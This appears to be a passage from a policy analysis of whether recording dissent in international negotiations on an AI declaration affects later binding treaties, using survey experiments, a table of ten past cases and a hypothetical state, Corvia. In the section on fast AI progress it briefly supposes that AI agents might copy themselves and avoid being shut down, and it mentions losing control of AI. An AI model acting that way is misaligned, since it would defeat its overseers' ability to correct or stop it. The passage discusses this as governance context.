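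Disagreement did not significantly reduce trust in the source. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased trust, by 0.09 standard deviations, and did not significantly affect attitudes. A scientific panel that wants to keep public support therefore has some reason to describe a disagreement as a gap in knowledge, though doing so would mislead the public.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) examined the effect of telling people that scientists agree, rather than disagree. Researchers told some of the 10,527 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This raised participants' estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial change, but raised their support for public action by only 0.02, which is hardly distinguishable from zero. The participants were volunteers,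 younger and better educated than their countries' populations, and they saw a single message. Even so, if changing what people believe about scientific agreement barely changes their views on policy, the argument that recorded dissent hinders regulation is somewhat weaker.

Before reading the message, participants guessed on average that 85 percent of scientists agreed. This doesn't fit well with Aklin and Urpelainen's idea that people assume near-complete agreement. Participants may have guessed lower because they had been hearing about disputes over climate change for decades. Public argument about AI risk is also common, so one more dissent in a UN report may add little to what people already assume.

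Surveys can overstate how much a belief that scientists agree increases support for policy. McCright (2013) confirmed in a national survey of Americans that people who think scientists agree about global warming are more likely to support climate policy. But political views influenced both answers. Some people probably first decide what they want the government to do and then judge the scientists accordingly.

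There are fewer experiments on AI, and the closest study tests the effect of agreement rather than dissent. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research. People who saw the messages thought scientists agreed more, which made them more hopeful and more favourable. Supporting research into useful AI is different from supporting limits on dangerous AI, so the result shows only that people's opinions on AI can respond to what they hear about expert agreement.

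In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, which gives a better idea of how much a small drop in support would matter. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. When they chose between hypothetical proposals, one that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. People who thought AI was risky supported regulation more strongly, so a dissent that made the risk seem smaller could plausibly reduce support, though from a high level.

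The survey also suggests that public opinion is not holding back a treaty. Americans were among the keenest on safety, yet their government has put innovation first. The findings on international rules are less helpful to supporters of a treaty. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but in the two countries whose participation matters most, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

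### The cases side by side

The table lists ten negotiations in which governments recorded a disagreement and some governments wanted a binding result. It leaves out scientific reports and technical standards, which have other purposes. The years run from the date of the record to December 2026 unless something ended the count earlier.

| Case | Device | Kind of disagreement | Binding result | Years taken | Does it bind the objectors? |
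|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea | Chairs' texts, 1975 | Values | Treaty in force | 7 to adoption, 19 to entry into force | No |
| Nuclear test ban | Bracketed text, 1994 | Values and legal form | Treaty not in force | 2 to adoption, 32 so far | No |
| Biological weapons protocol | Bracketed text, 1997 | Legal form | None | Talks failed after 4 | There is no rule |
| Cancún climate decisions | Overridden objection, 2010 | Legal form | Paris Agreement | 5 to adoption, 6 to entry into force | Yes, Bolivia joined |
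| Doha amendment | Overridden objection, 2012 | Costs and procedure | Amendment in force | Adopted at once, 8 to entry into force | Not Russia |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Vote, 2013 | Content of the rules | Treaty in force | Under 2 to entry into force | No |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Vote on a report, 2016 | Values and legal form | Treaty in force | 1 to adoption, 4 to entry into force | No |
| Cybersecurity | Chair's summary, 2021 | Legal form and existing law | None | 5 so far | There is no rule |
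| Council of Europe AI convention | Bracketed options, 2023 | Legal form | Treaty not in force | Under 1 to adoption, nearly 3 so far | Unknown, since the draft did not name them |
| Autonomous weapons | Chair's summary, 2018, then a rolling text | Legal form | None so far | 8 so far | There is no rule |

Seven of the ten produced a treaty or an amendment, and five of those are in force. Recorded disagreement evidently doesn't prevent a binding rule, but the rule seldom binds the governments that objected. Bolivia is the only clear exception. It is bound by the Paris Agreement, which relies on the voluntary pledges Bolivia had complained about at Cancún.

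Hardly any of these disputes were about facts. The closest was the dispute over the biological weapons protocol, in which the United States argued that the inspections would not work. Otherwise, governments disagreed about who should give up what, and whether a court or a rival could hold them to their commitments. We can therefore learn little from these negotiations about whether a factual dispute about AI risk will fade as evidence arrives.

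The durations are only roughly comparable because they are counted from different stages of a negotiation. Delegates put brackets in a draft near the start, while a president overrides an objection at the very end. This is partly why the Doha amendment looks quick to adopt and the law of the sea slow.

### Why a hard subject can make dissent look harmful

Even a much longer table would not show whether recording dissent helps. Governments record more dissents and conclude fewer treaties on hard subjects, so recorded dissent would be correlated with fewer treaties even if it had no effect on them.

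Recording dissent can appear to make a treaty less likely even when it has no effect, if governments dissent more often on hard subjects. Suppose there are 100 negotiations, half on easy subjects and half on hard ones. Easy subjects lead to a treaty 80 percent of the time and hard subjects 20 percent, whether or not anyone records a dissent. Governments record a dissent in 10 of the easy negotiations and 40 of the hard ones. The 50 negotiations with a dissent then produce 8 + 8 = 16 treaties (32 percent), while the 50 without one produce 32 + 2 = 34 (68 percent). A researcher who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that recording dissent roughly halves the chance of a treaty.

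The bias can also make recorded dissent look more helpful than it is. Delegates draft footnotes to an agreement only when they are fairly close to reaching one. When talks collapse, as they did at the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, there may be no adopted text for a dissent to accompany. Researchers who count only negotiations that produced a text will therefore leave out many of the worst failures.

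A fair comparison would need two conferences that differ only in whether they record disagreement. Suppose the same forty governments meet twice to adopt a declaration on AI, with the same draft, instructions and chair. At both meetings Corvia, an invented state, says it doubts the forecast about losing control of AI but lets the text pass. The secretariat prints Corvia's objection under the declaration at one conference and leaves it out at the other. If only one of the declarations has become a treaty ten years later, the obvious explanation is that printing the objection made the difference.

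In practice the secretariat could toss a coin to decide whether to print Corvia's objection. If it does this after the delegates have adopted the text, comparing the two conferences shows how a printed objection affects later talks. If it announces the result on the first morning and Corvia learns that it cannot record an objection, Corvia might block the declaration or insist on "possible" instead of "likely". That would test the first premise of the argument that dissent helps, but the two conferences would no longer end with the same text.

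One pair of conferences would not be enough either, because a treaty can succeed or fail by luck. Even if recording dissent raised the chance of a treaty from 30 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 350 conferences of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. They would also have to decide what counts as success. Corvia might join a weak treaty after one conference and stay outside a strong one after the other, and it is not obvious which result is better.

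Researchers could test part of this question by showing officials or legislators the same AI declaration, with a dissent attached to half the copies, and asking whether they would support a binding version. The results could help show whether a recorded dissent makes refusal easier and whether it lowers support, among people closer to the decision than the volunteers in most studies. They could not show what happens over ten years of negotiation.

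### What changes if AI advances quickly

Corvia's objection is about a forecast, and forecasts about AI can go out of date before delegates meet again. The International AI Safety Report revised its assessment of loss of control within thirteen months, and the CCW group's new mandate alone lasts two years.

Fast AI progress gives some support to the argument that recording dissent helps. If Corvia wrote in 2026 that it would need to see AI agents copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and evaluators report this in 2027, the other governments can ask Corvia to withdraw its objection. They could not do this if Corvia had merely blocked the text. If Corvia refuses, it probably had another reason for objecting, such as not wanting a binding rule.

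But the old objection stays in print. Someone who opposes regulation in 2029 can still quote what Corvia believed in 2026, and few readers will check the date. The accepted text may become just as outdated, and so less useful as a starting point, if its definitions describe systems that nobody uses any more. Disputes over values may even grow, since Dunmark might have more fraud to worry about.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that uncontrolled AI is increasingly seen as dangerous and that this gives governments more room to cooperate. Its evidence includes the expert warnings of 2023, the Bletchley declaration later that year and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in Seoul in 2024. These are real steps, but none is binding, and the American government has since opposed the UN's scientific panel and voted against negotiations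 on autonomous weapons. AI advanced a great deal over the same period, and a country that leads in AI may now see more danger both in losing control of it and in accepting limits that a rival might evade.

Nuclear safety is an encouraging precedent for acting quickly after a shock. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about a release of radiation. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments drew on them to write a treaty on early notification. They adopted it in September, and it entered into force in October. Having a text ready clearly helped. It also helped that the treaty required little more than telling neighbouring countries about an accident, a much smaller demand than limiting what AI companies may build.

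Governments were able to learn from Chernobyl. Some of the experts who worry most about losing control of AI doubt that governments would have a similar chance to learn after losing control. If they are right, governments would have to agree on a binding rule beforehand, while Corvia's objection was still reasonable.
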